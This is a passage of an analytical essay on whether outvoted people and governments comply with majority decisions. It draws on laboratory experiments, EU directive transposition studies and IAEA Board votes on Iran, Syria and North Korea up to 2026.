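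The 2019 paper also contains a new experiment, in which the vote had no clear effect. At the University of York, 216 students spent 20 minutes adding up sets of two-digit numbers, with the option of browsing the internet instead. Some groups of three voted on whether to earn a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer, while a computer chose for the others. Students whose group had voted to be paid per answer got about 48 sums right, compared with 41 where the computer had imposed that option. After reweighting, the difference fell from 7 sums to fewer than 4 and was not statistically significant.

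In the York experiment, participants' earnings did not depend on how hard others worked, so they had no reason to care whether others would respond to the new rule. The researchers therefore suspect that democratic choice changes behaviour mainly through expectations about other people. Tyran and Feld's results also suggest this. However, the York estimate is imprecise and does not rule out an effect of up to nine sums.

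### The people who voted no

In the Brown experiment, the average effect of the vote hid a difference between winners and losers. Among students who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated when the vote brought in the fine and 58% when the computer imposed it. Among students who had voted against it, the figures were 41% and 42%. This suggests that a democratic decision makes its supporters more cooperative without making its opponents less so.

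That comparison is between 17 students who opposed a fine that their group adopted and 31 who opposed one that the computer imposed. With so few people, the margin of error is nearly 30 points either way, so losing could have had a considerable effect, good or bad, that went undetected. Some of the 17 had probably not been outvoted, because groups of four often split evenly and the computer then broke the tie. The students did not learn the tally, so the experiment could not test whether opponents would have accepted a lopsided defeat more readily than a narrow one.

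The opponents did respond to the fine itself. When their group had voted the fine down, 15% of them cooperated, compared with 41% when it had voted the fine in. In York, 15 students voted for flat pay but were outvoted and got the piece rate. They solved twice as many sums as students who had wanted flat pay and received it. This group is also very small, but its members evidently did not give up earnings by working less in protest.

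Opponents' behaviour at Brown also changed during the game. Between the third and sixth rounds after the vote, opponents under a voted fine cooperated about 30 points more than those under an imposed one. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute this partly to opponents repeatedly meeting supporters who cooperated. The difference faded in the last four rounds. If states behave similarly, researchers who check compliance shortly after a vote may miss an improvement that comes later, once the outvoted governments have seen what the others do.

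None of these experiments tests how the voting threshold affects whether people accept a lost vote. The votes at Brown and York all used simple majority. The laboratory juries of 2000 compared unanimity with majority rule, but the researchers studied how people voted, and nobody had to obey the verdict.

A direct test would randomly assign groups of nine to a threshold of five or seven votes, then compare only the groups that adopted a rule by 7 votes to 2. Any difference in the losers' behaviour would then come from the threshold and not from the size of the majority. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in obedience from 40% to 50%, researchers would need about 390 outvoted participants under each threshold. With two losers per group, that would take about 3,500 people if every group split 7 to 2, and more if some did not.

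### From students to governments

The stakes at Brown were very small. Without the fine, a player who defected against a cooperator earned an extra 20 cents. A state that hides a weapons programme may believe that its survival depends on it, and the little goodwill that a fair procedure creates is unlikely to outweigh that. The same goodwill might be enough for a late report or a modest change to a shipping standard. The experiments are therefore a better guide to minor, routine obligations than to the disputes that reach the Security Council.

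The kind of decision matters too. The students voted on a rule that would apply to all of them, so a vote in favour gave some indication of how the voters themselves would behave. Votes on catch limits and pollution standards are similar, since a government may be willing to bear the cost if it expects its competitors to do so. A finding against a single state is different. When 23 governments on the IAEA Board voted in September 2026 to report Iran, their votes did not show whether they were ready to admit inspectors themselves, and Iran had no reason to expect more cooperation from others in return.

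A seat on the council may also matter more than the threshold. In a randomised field experiment by Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2012), personal involvement in a decision did the most to strengthen belief in its legitimacy. Raising the threshold on the IAEA Board would not involve the many members without a seat any more. Generalising from individuals to foreign ministries is a large step, but the result is consistent with the long dispute over seats.

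Another difference could make governments comply more than the students did. The students were anonymous and changed partners every round, so they had no reputation to protect and much less stake in future cooperation.

Citizens' opinions matter because elected governments answer to voters, who may punish a government for defying a body they consider legitimate. The climate survey suggests that the voting rule alone would not turn many people against a body, but Anderson and colleagues warn that politicians and the media could still provoke a backlash by presenting a loss of national control as harmful. A government that has just lost a vote has a strong incentive to do this, and the survey did not expose participants to such a campaign.

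Firms resemble the experiments' participants even less, because they have to open their plants or change their products without having had a vote. The closest comparison is with the rules imposed in the laboratory. In York, students whom the computer assigned to the piece rate solved about twice as many sums as those it assigned to flat pay. That suggests a chemical company's compliance will depend much more on how its own government punishes it for breaking a rule than on how many governments voted for the rule.

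## Statistics on outvoted governments

A government that loses a vote in the European Union usually still has to write the result into its own law. The EU therefore has the largest record of how governments, rather than students or survey participants, treat decisions they opposed.

EU laws pass through the Council of the European Union, where each of the 27 member states has one minister. Most laws need a qualified majority of at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population between them. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. Until 2014 the larger states had more votes, and most of the research covers that older rule. Some subjects, such as taxation, still require unanimity, but an abstention does not block a unanimous decision.

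Many of these laws are directives, which set a goal and a deadline but let each government choose the national legislation to achieve the goal. Passing that legislation is called transposition. Governments have about two years on average, and must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of the laws they pass. A government can fall short by failing to notify the Commission, legislating late, or passing a law that does not do what the directive requires.

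### Who counts as an opponent

The Council of the European Union publishes its votes even on minor technical laws. Its *Voting result* (2026), for example, gives the outcome for a directive on energy meters and charging equipment for electric vehicles. Researchers can therefore look up which governments were outvoted, but this happens rarely. Pircher (2017), in *Member states' opposition in the Council of the European Union*, counted 439 directives between 2000 and 2008. At least one government voted no or abstained on 75 of them, or 17%. Governments cast 136 such votes in total, at most about 2% of all the votes they could have cast. Between 2010 and 2016, the share of contested directives rose to 26%.

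As in other bodies that prefer consensus, a government may vote for a directive it dislikes, which makes comparisons based on votes less accurate. Suppose ten of the 27 governments dislike a directive but only two vote no. If governments that dislike it are late half the time and the others 30% of the time, the real gap is 20 percentage points. But the eight that dislike it and vote yes raise the average among the remaining 25 to 36%, so a researcher who compares governments by vote finds a gap of only 14 points.

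A no vote can also mean that a government wanted a stricter law. Austria opposed 12 directives in the period Pircher studied, with five no votes and seven abstentions. It thought the directive on chickens kept for meat did too little to protect animals, and it kept its own stricter standards. Pircher set aside four of the 12 because Austria had not objected to any provision it would have to put into national law.

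Many researchers ignore votes and measure how far the final text is from what each government wanted. A government that asked for a limit of 10 and got 50 has more reason to cheat than one that asked for 40, even if both voted yes.

### The largest study

König and Luetgert (2008), in *Troubles with Transposition*, studied nearly 1,600 directives in 15 states from 1986 to 2002. After excluding directives with no recorded deadline and similar cases, they had about 17,000 state-directive pairs. In 16% of these, the EU's database contained no national law. Where governments had reported laws, at least one was late in 46% of cases.

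The study estimated conflict from party manifestos. Each government received a score based on its parties' statements on a policy area, and the level of conflict in the Council was the distance between the two governments furthest apart. All states have the same conflict score for a given policy area at a given time, so this measure cannot show whether the governments that reported nothing were the ones that had objected. The manifesto scores are also crude, because on energy and the environment they count support for a larger welfare state in the same direction as support for protecting nature.

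Governments were more likely to report nothing when conflict was high. For a government with the average risk of reporting nothing, about 18% in König and Luetgert's model, an increase of one standard deviation in conflict raises that risk to about 22%. The second figure is a rough conversion, because König and Luetgert do not express the effect in percentages.

König and Luetgert also tested the decision threshold. Governments were more likely to report laws for directives that required unanimity than for those that required a qualified majority, but the same conversion puts the difference at about 0.2 percentage points, which is negligible. The comparison is imperfect because unanimity applies to more sensitive subjects and because they put both rules on a single scale with minor directives that the Commission adopts itself. But according to Pircher, most other studies found no relationship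 between the decision rule and compliance, and Luetgert and Dannwolf (2009) found that majority voting was associated with better transposition. If unanimity made governments much more willing to comply, these results would probably show some sign of it.

These figures depend on how complete the database is. König and Luetgert cite a study of transport policy in five countries which found that the database held roughly 80% of the relevant national laws, so some of the missing reports may be gaps in the records. However, the missing reports correlate strongly with the Commission's formal letters about missing notifications. A more basic limit, which Hartlapp and Falkner (2008) point out in *Problems of operationalisation and data*, is that such statistics are only indirect evidence of whether a state complies.

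### Where the studies disagree

Thomson, Torenvlied and Arregui (2007), in *The paradox of compliance*, looked at each state's own disagreement with a directive. They distinguished delays from infringements, the cases that the Commission opens against states for breaking EU law. Infringements were more likely when a state disagreed with the content and the directive left it little discretion, but more discretion tended to lead to longer delays.

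This makes sense if a government that dislikes a detailed directive has no lawful way to soften it. A loosely worded directive gives the government discretion, but ministries and parliament then have to agree on how to use it, which takes time. Discretion can therefore appear harmful or helpful depending on whether one looks only at delays or only at infringements.

Pircher reviews several other studies, including an early one by Falkner and colleagues (2004), who examined 26 infringement cases involving six labour directives across the 15 member states of the time. They found that governments that had lost in Brussels only occasionally resisted at home, which they called "opposition through the backdoor".

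| Study | How opposition was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falkner and colleagues (2004) | Earlier opposition, traced case by case | Explains a few infringements |
| Linos (2007) | Votes on directives | No correlation with delay |
| Thomson and colleagues | Distance between the outcome a state wanted and the directive | More infringements where discretion is low |
| König and Luetgert | Conflict among all governments, from manifestos | More missing notifications |
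| Zhelyazkova (2013) | Objections to particular provisions | Less correct and less timely transposition |
| König and Mäder (2013) | Degree of a state's disagreement | Higher probability of a compliance deficit |
| Pircher | Austria's no votes and abstentions | Opposition mattered in three of eight cases |

The studies that measure states' disagreement with a directive's content mostly find an effect on compliance, while Linos, who used votes, does not. Votes may be a blunter measure, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because Thomson's solo 2007 reanalysis of the six labour directives found no relationship between a state's disagreement and its compliance. With so few directives, the reanalysis could easily have missed a real effect.

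### Austria's eight directives

Falkner and colleagues chose their cases from infringements, so those cases could not show how often a government opposes a directive and then implements it properly. Pircher used official records and 22 interviews to find out what happened to each of the eight remaining directives that Austria had opposed.

Austria passed two of the laws on time. The other six were late by between 16 days (a directive on railway workers) and almost five years (one on storing bull semen). That looks worse than Austria's usual record, since in König and Luetgert's figures for 1995 to 2002, at least one law was late in 45% of the cases Austria reported. But if 45% were the true rate, chance would produce six or more late cases out of eight about 9% of the time. The two studies also define lateness differently.

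The officials Pircher interviewed mostly blamed the delays on domestic events. Austria's governing coalition collapsed in 2002, which held up directives on tobacco products and swine fever by about ten months each. A packaging directive was 409 days late because Austria tied it to a wider reform of waste law. Officials may prefer blaming an election to admitting that they delayed on purpose. Austria was the last member state to transpose a directive on liability for environmental damage. Three interviewees said Austria's earlier vote against it had made no difference, and a fourth said it had mattered a great deal.

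Pircher concludes that opposition played a part in three cases, all of which required large changes to Austrian law. In one, a directive called for a national firearms register. Austria abstained because it feared the cost and the work, but then passed the law 13 days early. Owners registered only 250,000 of an estimated two to three million weapons by the deadline. The difficulty of the task explains the abstention and probably also the poor result, so this case has the same selection problem.

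The official statistics would not have shown the problems in two of the three cases. The firearms law was on time, and the Commission at first accepted Austria's existing rules on bull semen as sufficient. Lawsuits later revealed that those rules broke EU law on the point to which Austria had objected.

### Capacity and politics at home

Differences between countries are much larger than the effect of conflict in the Council. In König and Luetgert's data, Portugal had at least one late law in 68% of the cases it reported and Denmark in 30%. Federal states were slower, and so were governments that needed several national laws to transpose one directive. Austria needed 14 laws, at federal and state level, to transpose the liability directive. Linos found that a government's capacity mattered as much as its willingness. Thomson and colleagues, however, found no country-specific effects in their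 cases.

König and Luetgert's model cannot show whether conflict in the Council or domestic politics matters more, because it uses Council conflict only to explain whether a state reports any law, and domestic factors only to explain how late the laws are. Their findings on parliaments are also confusing, since the abstract links more parliamentary legislation to delay but the estimate has the opposite sign.

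A government's compliance may also depend on whether others comply. Participants in the laboratory cooperated more when they expected others to. Similarly, in a simpler version of the model, a state was less likely to report a law when many others had failed to do so or were late, but this effect disappeared in the full model.

A government's vote does not always predict whether it will comply, and a later change of government can matter more than the vote. In September 2015 the Council decided by qualified majority to move asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania voted no. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in the EU's Court of Justice and lost, and Hungary took in nobody. Romania accepted several hundred people despite its no vote. Poland voted yes, but a new government took office two months later and accepted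 nobody.

### A court behind the vote

When an EU government ignores a directive, the Commission usually sends a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion that sets out the breach, and can finally take the state to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. The Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over directive delay* describes a typical case. Member states had until December 2020 to transpose a new telecommunications code. The Commission opened proceedings the following February, sent reasoned opinions to 18 states in September, and later referred ten to the Court. Presumably most of the other eight had acted by then. Such cases are routine. The European Commission's *July infringements package* (2025) mentions 64 that it was closing because the states had resolved the problem.

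Companies and citizens also help the Commission. König and Luetgert cite an estimate that more than half of infringement cases began with a private complaint. Hardly anyone outside government could complain that a state has hidden nuclear material, and neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can fine a member.

The modest effect of opposition in the EU has two possible explanations. Governments may care little about losing a vote, or they may care a good deal but comply because they could be fined. If the second is right, outvoted states would comply less in a body without a court. Comparing the years before and after December 2009 could help test this. Since then, the Court has been able to fine a state the first time it rules that the state failed to notify its laws implementing a directive. Previously, it could do so only if the state ignored a first judgment. If governments that disliked a directive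 used to lag behind the others and the gap shrank after 2009, that would suggest that the threat of fines offsets part of the effect of opposition.

Even without fines, EU governments have unusual reasons to accept losing votes. Austria opposed the second-largest share of the directives that the Council adopted between 2000 and 2008, after Belgium, yet that share was under 3%. A government that gets an acceptable result 97% of the time, and whose companies depend on access to the common market, has a lot to lose by defying the few directives it opposed. A state under investigation by an inspection body may have nothing comparable to lose.

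### Testing the effect outside the EU

Similar figures from an organisation that cannot fine its members would be useful. Comparing how governments vote on a treaty with whether they later join it provides little evidence about the effects of being outvoted. None of the three states that voted against the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 has joined, while most of its supporters have, and China, which abstained, joined in 2020. But the three opponents would probably not have joined even if the vote had gone differently, and they are not disobeying the treaty, because it does not bind them.

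Labour conventions raise the same difficulty. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopts them at its annual conference by a two-thirds majority of delegates, who represent governments, employers and workers. A convention binds only the states that ratify it. If governments that voted against a convention ratify it less often, that mainly shows that their opposition was sincere.

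The ILO's constitution does impose one duty on outvoted governments too. Every member must put a new convention before its legislature, or whichever authority can act on it, within a year, or 18 months in exceptional circumstances, however it voted and whether or not it intends to ratify. The ILO records which governments do so, and no court can fine those that do not. Researchers could compare how punctual the same government is after conventions it supported and after conventions it opposed, which would take account of differences in administrative capacity. Because the duty requires very little of governments, the results would be better evidence about compliance with minor obligations, such as filing reports on time, than about compliance with demanding ones, such as closing a laboratory.

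## Nuclear inspections and the votes on Iran

The IAEA cannot fine a government that ignores its Board, so its dealings with Iran show how a state behaves when no court can enforce a vote. Between 2003 and August 2005 the Board adopted all its resolutions on Iran without a vote. Since then it has voted on more than a dozen. Iran has therefore faced similar demands under both procedures, although its leaders and nuclear programme changed a good deal in the meantime.

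The dispute began in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. Iran's safeguards agreement obliges it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify the declaration. The Board has also asked for concessions that the agreement does not require, including suspending enrichment and applying the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice.

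The table lists the main decisions. It leaves out three votes between 2009 and 2012 and two resolutions from 2004 that passed without a vote.

| Date | Yes–no–abstain | Main demand or decision | Iran's response within about three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2003 | No vote | Suspend enrichment and declare all nuclear activities by 31 October | Agreed to suspend enrichment and submitted a declaration, which proved incomplete |
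| 26 November 2003 | No vote | Sign the Additional Protocol | Signed it on 18 December |
| 18 June 2004 | No vote | Cooperate fully and widen the suspension | Resumed making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium |
| 18 September 2004 | No vote | Suspend all enrichment-related work | Refused, then agreed in November in talks with European governments |
| 11 August 2005 | No vote | Restore the suspension, which Iran had just broken | Kept converting uranium into the gas used for enrichment |
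| 24 September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Finding of non-compliance; restore the suspension | Kept converting uranium, but let inspectors into the Parchin military site |
| 4 February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Report to the Security Council; suspend enrichment | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol and enriched uranium to about 3.5% |
| 19 June 2020 | 25–2–7 | Access to two undeclared sites | Granted access in August |
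| 8 June 2022 | 30–2–3 | Explain uranium traces at undeclared sites | Removed 27 monitoring cameras |
| 17 November 2022 | 26–2–5 | Explain the traces without delay | Began enriching to 60% at Fordow |
| 5 June 2024 | 20–2–12 | Explain the traces; cooperate on monitoring | Installed more advanced centrifuges at Fordow |
| 21 November 2024 | 19–3–12 | The same, and a comprehensive IAEA report | Sharply raised output of 60% uranium, but accepted closer monitoring at Fordow |
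| 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Finding of non-compliance; explain the traces | Announced a new enrichment site; suspended cooperation after the June strikes |
| 20 November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Account for enriched uranium and give access | Cancelled an inspection agreement |
| 10 June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Full information and access without delay | Gave no information on its declared sites and no access to them |
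| 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Report to the Security Council; remedy the non-compliance | Allowed inspections only at Bushehr |

### Consensus and defiance

Iran complied more often after consensus decisions, but the Board's procedure may not be the reason. Iran largely met the main demand after three of the five decisions that the Board took without a vote, and after only one of the eleven that it voted on. All five consensus decisions date from 2003 to 2005, soon after the United States invaded Iraq and while France, Germany and the United Kingdom were offering Iran negotiations and the prospect of trade. Either the invasion or the offer could explain Iran's concessions.

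The Board also had to weaken its early decisions to reach consensus. In November 2003, the United States wanted a formal finding of non-compliance, which would have sent the case to the Security Council. European governments resisted, and the Board deplored Iran's breaches without calling them non-compliance. Governments accept a decision more easily when it leaves out the part they fear most.

The best available comparison of decisions made with and without a vote comes from 2005. On 11 August the Board urged Iran, without a vote, to stop converting uranium. On 24 September the same 35 governments repeated the demand by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and added a finding of non-compliance. Iran refused both times, but it let inspectors into the Parchin military site on 1 November, after the vote. The comparison is imperfect because the September text was harsher and Iran had only six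 weeks to respond to the August one, but it does not support the idea that a vote made Iran less cooperative.

The size of the majority does not predict Iran's behaviour either. The resolution of June 2022 passed by 30 votes to 2, the widest margin in the table, and Iran responded by removing cameras. A resolution two years earlier had fewer supporters and more abstentions, yet it preceded Iran's clearest concession to a contested demand, when Iran let inspectors take samples at two sites it had kept closed for months.

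The samples contained traces of uranium, which became part of the case for later resolutions. This gave Iran a reason to regret admitting the inspectors, and it would have had the same reason if the Board's request had been unanimous.

### Retaliation before the war

Some of Iran's responses look like retaliation for Board resolutions. In November 2022, it began enriching to 60% at Fordow five days after a Board vote, and Iranian media presented the step as a reply. Iran had already been enriching to that level at Natanz since April 2021, when it started within days of sabotage there, so the 2022 vote did not cause the move to 60%. But the vote probably did prompt Iran to open a second production line at Fordow, which is built inside a mountain.

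The November 2024 vote is better evidence for the critics. Shortly before it, Iran had offered to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60% if the Board did not censure it, and the IAEA confirmed that preparations had begun. The sponsors went ahead with the resolution, and Iran dropped the offer and raised production. The stock grew by about 18 kg, to 182 kg, in the quarter before the vote and by more than 90 kg in the quarter after.

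The vote may not have caused all of that increase, because Iran had other reasons to want leverage. Donald Trump, who had taken the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal, had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, and Israel had bombed Iranian air defences in October. Still, the sponsors gave up an offer that would have limited Iran's most dangerous stockpile, at least temporarily, for a resolution that brought no answers about the uranium traces.

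Iran usually retaliated against the Board by withdrawing cooperation it regarded as voluntary, which let it avoid openly renouncing its basic obligations. The 27 cameras it removed in 2022 were part of the extra monitoring under the 2015 deal, while some 40 that its safeguards agreement required stayed in place. In 2006 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified.

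The largest loss of access before the war came in February 2021, when Iran again stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the additional monitoring under the nuclear deal. Iran acted under a domestic law rather than in response to a Board vote. Its parliament had passed the law in December 2020, days after the assassination of the country's best-known nuclear scientist, to pressure the United States into lifting sanctions.

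Iran also retaliated when the Board was united. Within a week of the consensus resolution of June 2004, it told the IAEA that it would resume making centrifuges. Criticism can therefore provoke a government even when no Board member opposes it. In September 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna complained that the Board had "nonconsensually adopted" another political resolution (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Iran's conduct in 2004 and 2005 makes it doubtful that consensus would have changed its answer.

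### The bombing and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time since 2005. According to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), 19 governments voted in favour, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. Eleven abstained, and Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) bases the finding on Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces and to reveal where the material and contaminated equipment had gone. The Board had asked for cooperation on these matters in five resolutions since 2020.

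Iran responded at once by announcing that it would build a new enrichment facility in a secure place and replace old centrifuges at Fordow with advanced ones, according to Alfapress' *UN: Iran has violated nuclear obligations*. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined later that month.

*IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran had declared a new enrichment facility at Esfahan just before the attack, and that IAEA inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, the day the strikes began. This timing helps to separate the effect of the vote from that of the bombs, because it shows that the contested finding of non-compliance had led Iran to expand its programme but not yet to shut inspectors out. More than a year later, the agency still did not know precisely where the facility was.

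After the strikes, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The suspension was to last until Iran's Supreme National Security Council determined that certain conditions had been met (IAEA, 2025). On 12 July, the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, wrote to Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, that they urgently needed to agree on how inspections could continue.

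Iran's leaders connect the 2025 vote with the bombing that followed. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that before the June 2026 vote, Araghchi reminded Board members that the attacks had come within 24 hours of the 2025 resolution, and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover. The resolution may have made the strikes easier to justify, though Israel can hardly have planned an operation of that size in a day. If the finding did provide cover, a unanimous one would have provided more, so Araghchi's complaint is an argument against making such findings during a military crisis, whatever the voting rule.

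In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. A separate dispute over United Nations sanctions soon complicated the agreement. The 2015 deal had suspended these sanctions under an unusual red-light rule. Once a party complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. According to the UN's *10,001st Meeting*, a draft resolution to keep them lifted got only 4 votes in favor, with 9 against and 2 abstentions. The sanctions returned at the end of September.

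The Board's vote of 20 November then led Iran to formally terminate the Cairo agreement. But Davenport reports that Iran had already declared the agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out. The vote therefore did not end a working inspection programme at the bombed sites.

Inspections were going somewhat better at the undamaged facilities. Grossi told the Board on 19 November that inspectors had returned to many of them (IAEA, 2025). Iran could still have withdrawn this limited access in protest. The access had largely disappeared by the summer of 2026, but the war had resumed on 28 February. Nobody can say how much of the access would have survived if the Board had kept quiet in November and the war had resumed anyway.

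Both 2026 votes took place during fighting between the United States and Iran. The June resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations Security Council resolutions* (2026), demanded complete information on Iran's nuclear material and all the access needed to verify it. American aircraft had struck Iran early that day, according to Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*. The sponsors say in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that over the next three months Iran provided no information about its declared facilities and no access to any of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in the week of the September vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran fired at American targets in Jordan.

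Iran had threatened to retaliate if the Board referred it to the Security Council, but it did not mention retaliation in its first reaction to the vote. Two weeks later, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. Access even improved slightly. When the Board met in November 2026, Grossi reported that the agency had inspected the Bushehr power reactor in the past quarter, but nowhere else in Iran (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

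This does not show that the referral worked. Iran says it authorised every inspection scheduled at Bushehr during the year, so there may have been none due there in the summer. The bombed sites remained closed, and the agency had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for about a year and a half. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure if enriched further.

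The dates support a modest version of the claim that the votes damaged cooperation. Because of the votes, Iran probably allowed less monitoring and showed less restraint before the war. But the votes cannot explain the closure of the enrichment plants, which began with the bombing.

### Syria and North Korea

Syria resembles Iran in that Israel bombed the site at the centre of the case, a building at Dair Alzour that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. But in Syria the bombing came almost four years before the Board's vote. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and then refused further access. The Board found Syria in non-compliance three years later, in June 2011.

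The Board was much more divided over that decision than over any of those on Iran. It passed by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half of the Board's members supported it. Syria had promised full cooperation in a letter shortly before the vote. IAEA officials went to Damascus that October but did not get the access or answers they wanted. The Security Council took no action, and civil war soon made inspections harder.

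Syria's broken promise is weak evidence that contested votes reduce compliance, because Syria had resisted just as firmly before the vote and its letter may have been an attempt to prevent one. It conceded little until 2024, when it allowed inspectors to take samples at three related locations. Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December, and its successor promised wider access in 2025. The 2011 tally cannot explain this change, since it stayed the same throughout.

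North Korea is a harder case for supporters of consensus. In February 1993 the Board called on it, without a vote, to admit inspectors to two suspected nuclear waste sites. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, but it later suspended its withdrawal. In January 2003 the Board deplored its conduct, again without a vote, and North Korea announced its withdrawal four days later. It had expelled the inspectors before the resolution, so the resolution did not cause that breach, but the withdrawal went ahead even though China and Russia had joined the consensus.

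In March 2004, three months after Libya renounced its weapons programme, the Board found it in non-compliance by consensus. Libya did not oppose the finding, and it cooperated. The Board agreed easily because Libya was already complying, so the case is misleading as evidence that consensus leads to compliance.

### Two accounts of the same votes

Iran, Russia and China argue that the Board is punishing Iran for the consequences of an attack on it. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said in November 2026 that blaming Iran for the disruption of monitoring would reverse cause and effect. The three governments also set conditions for the full return of inspectors, which Al-Manar lists as an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats and credible assurances that neither will recur. The IAEA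 cannot meet any of these conditions because it does not command the forces involved.

The objection to inspecting the bombed sites has some merit. The agency says no technical obstacle prevents its inspectors from going there, but a government at war may fear that the information they collect will help its enemies choose targets. But the war cannot explain the original finding, which concerned uranium traces the agency had been investigating since 2019. Iran had years of peace in which to provide credible answers. The complaint that the Board politicized a technical matter also fits that finding poorly, because the agency's staff had reached the technical conclusions before the governors voted.

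In September 2026 the resolution's sponsors, the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, argued that the Statute had obliged the Board to report Iran since June 2025, and that the Board had repeatedly put this off to give Iran time. Their statement, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), concludes that patience had not led to better cooperation. The Board took fifteen months to go from a finding to a referral, much longer than the just over four months it took in 2005 and 2006.

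But those fifteen months were a poor test of whether patience would win Iran's cooperation. The Board postponed the referral but adopted two further critical resolutions, UN sanctions returned, and the United States, one of the four sponsors, bombed Iran. Cooperation would have been surprising under those conditions, so its absence is weak evidence of how Iran would have responded to a less critical Board in peacetime.

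The sponsors also argued that the referral was necessary to show other states that safeguards are not optional, and the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, called it "crucial to uphold the Board's credibility". If the Board had stayed silent, a state considering a secret programme might have concluded that it could stall inspectors for years without consequences. This argument is plausible and would justify a vote even if Iran never complied. But it depends on what other governments would have done, so Iran's behaviour cannot confirm or refute it. Better evidence would be whether other states with unresolved safeguards questions became slower to answer during the fifteen months of delay.

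The credibility argument also has a weakness, because a referral that produces no action may draw attention to the Board's limits. Gulf News quoted Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention research organisation, calling the referral "an exercise in futility". At the Security Council's meeting on 27 October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access. Observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

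### What the abstentions signal

Only three governments opposed the Board's resolution in September 2026, but eight abstained. In 2024 and 2025, 11 or 12 abstained at each vote, compared with three in June 2022. Iran could take the abstentions as a sign that the sponsors were losing support.

Part of the change, however, comes from turnover. The IAEA's members replace a large part of the Board each September, so the figures for 2022 and 2024 describe different groups of governments. The last three votes are easier to compare because they all fell between the elections of 2025 and 2026, when the Board had the same 35 members. Support rose from 19 to 21 to 23, and abstentions fell from 12 to 10 to 8. On balance, four governments moved from abstaining to voting yes as the Board went from asking for information to referring Iran to the Security Council.

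A series of contested votes did not drive the undecided governments away. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors probably persuaded some of them, and American pressure may have helped. Expected vetoes in the UN Security Council may also have helped, since a government could support a referral without fearing that it would lead to sanctions or be used to authorise force.

The remaining abstentions are hard to interpret. A government might accept the inspectors' findings but think a referral would hinder diplomacy. It might object to censuring a country under attack, or avoid taking sides because it buys oil from one and weapons from the other. The Board meets in private, and an abstention looks the same whatever the reason. It does not amount to a judgement that the resolution is illegitimate, particularly under a rule that lets a government abstain without affecting the result.

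The thirteen governments that joined the four sponsors in proposing the September resolution were from Europe and the Americas, plus Australia and Japan. None was from Africa or the Middle East. Even a large majority may look like one political camp to a government outside it. Two or three African or Arab co-sponsors might do more for the Board's standing than the same number of extra European votes.

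A stricter threshold would have forced the sponsors to seek broader support. If resolutions needed votes from two-thirds of all members, or 24 votes, none of the six the Board has adopted since the start of 2024 would have passed with the votes it received. Under strict consensus, the Board could not have adopted any of the contested resolutions since 2005, including the one that preceded access to the two sites in 2020. The sponsors might have obtained milder texts, as they did in 2003, but a text that Russia and China could accept in 2026 would probably have left out the referral.

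Russia and China had once been willing to go further. They abstained when the Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, then voted to report it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and, when it refused, imposed sanctions before the end of the year. Iran still defied the Board and the Council for years, but it did so under sanctions, which the 23 votes of September 2026 could not bring about without Russia and China.

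## The chemical weapons body after it began to vote

The same regime has ruled Iran throughout its dispute with the IAEA, so it is hard to separate the effect of the Board's votes from the effect of who is in power. The two are easier to separate in Syria's case. OPCW members outvoted Syria in 2018 and 2021, and the decisions against it remained in force after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

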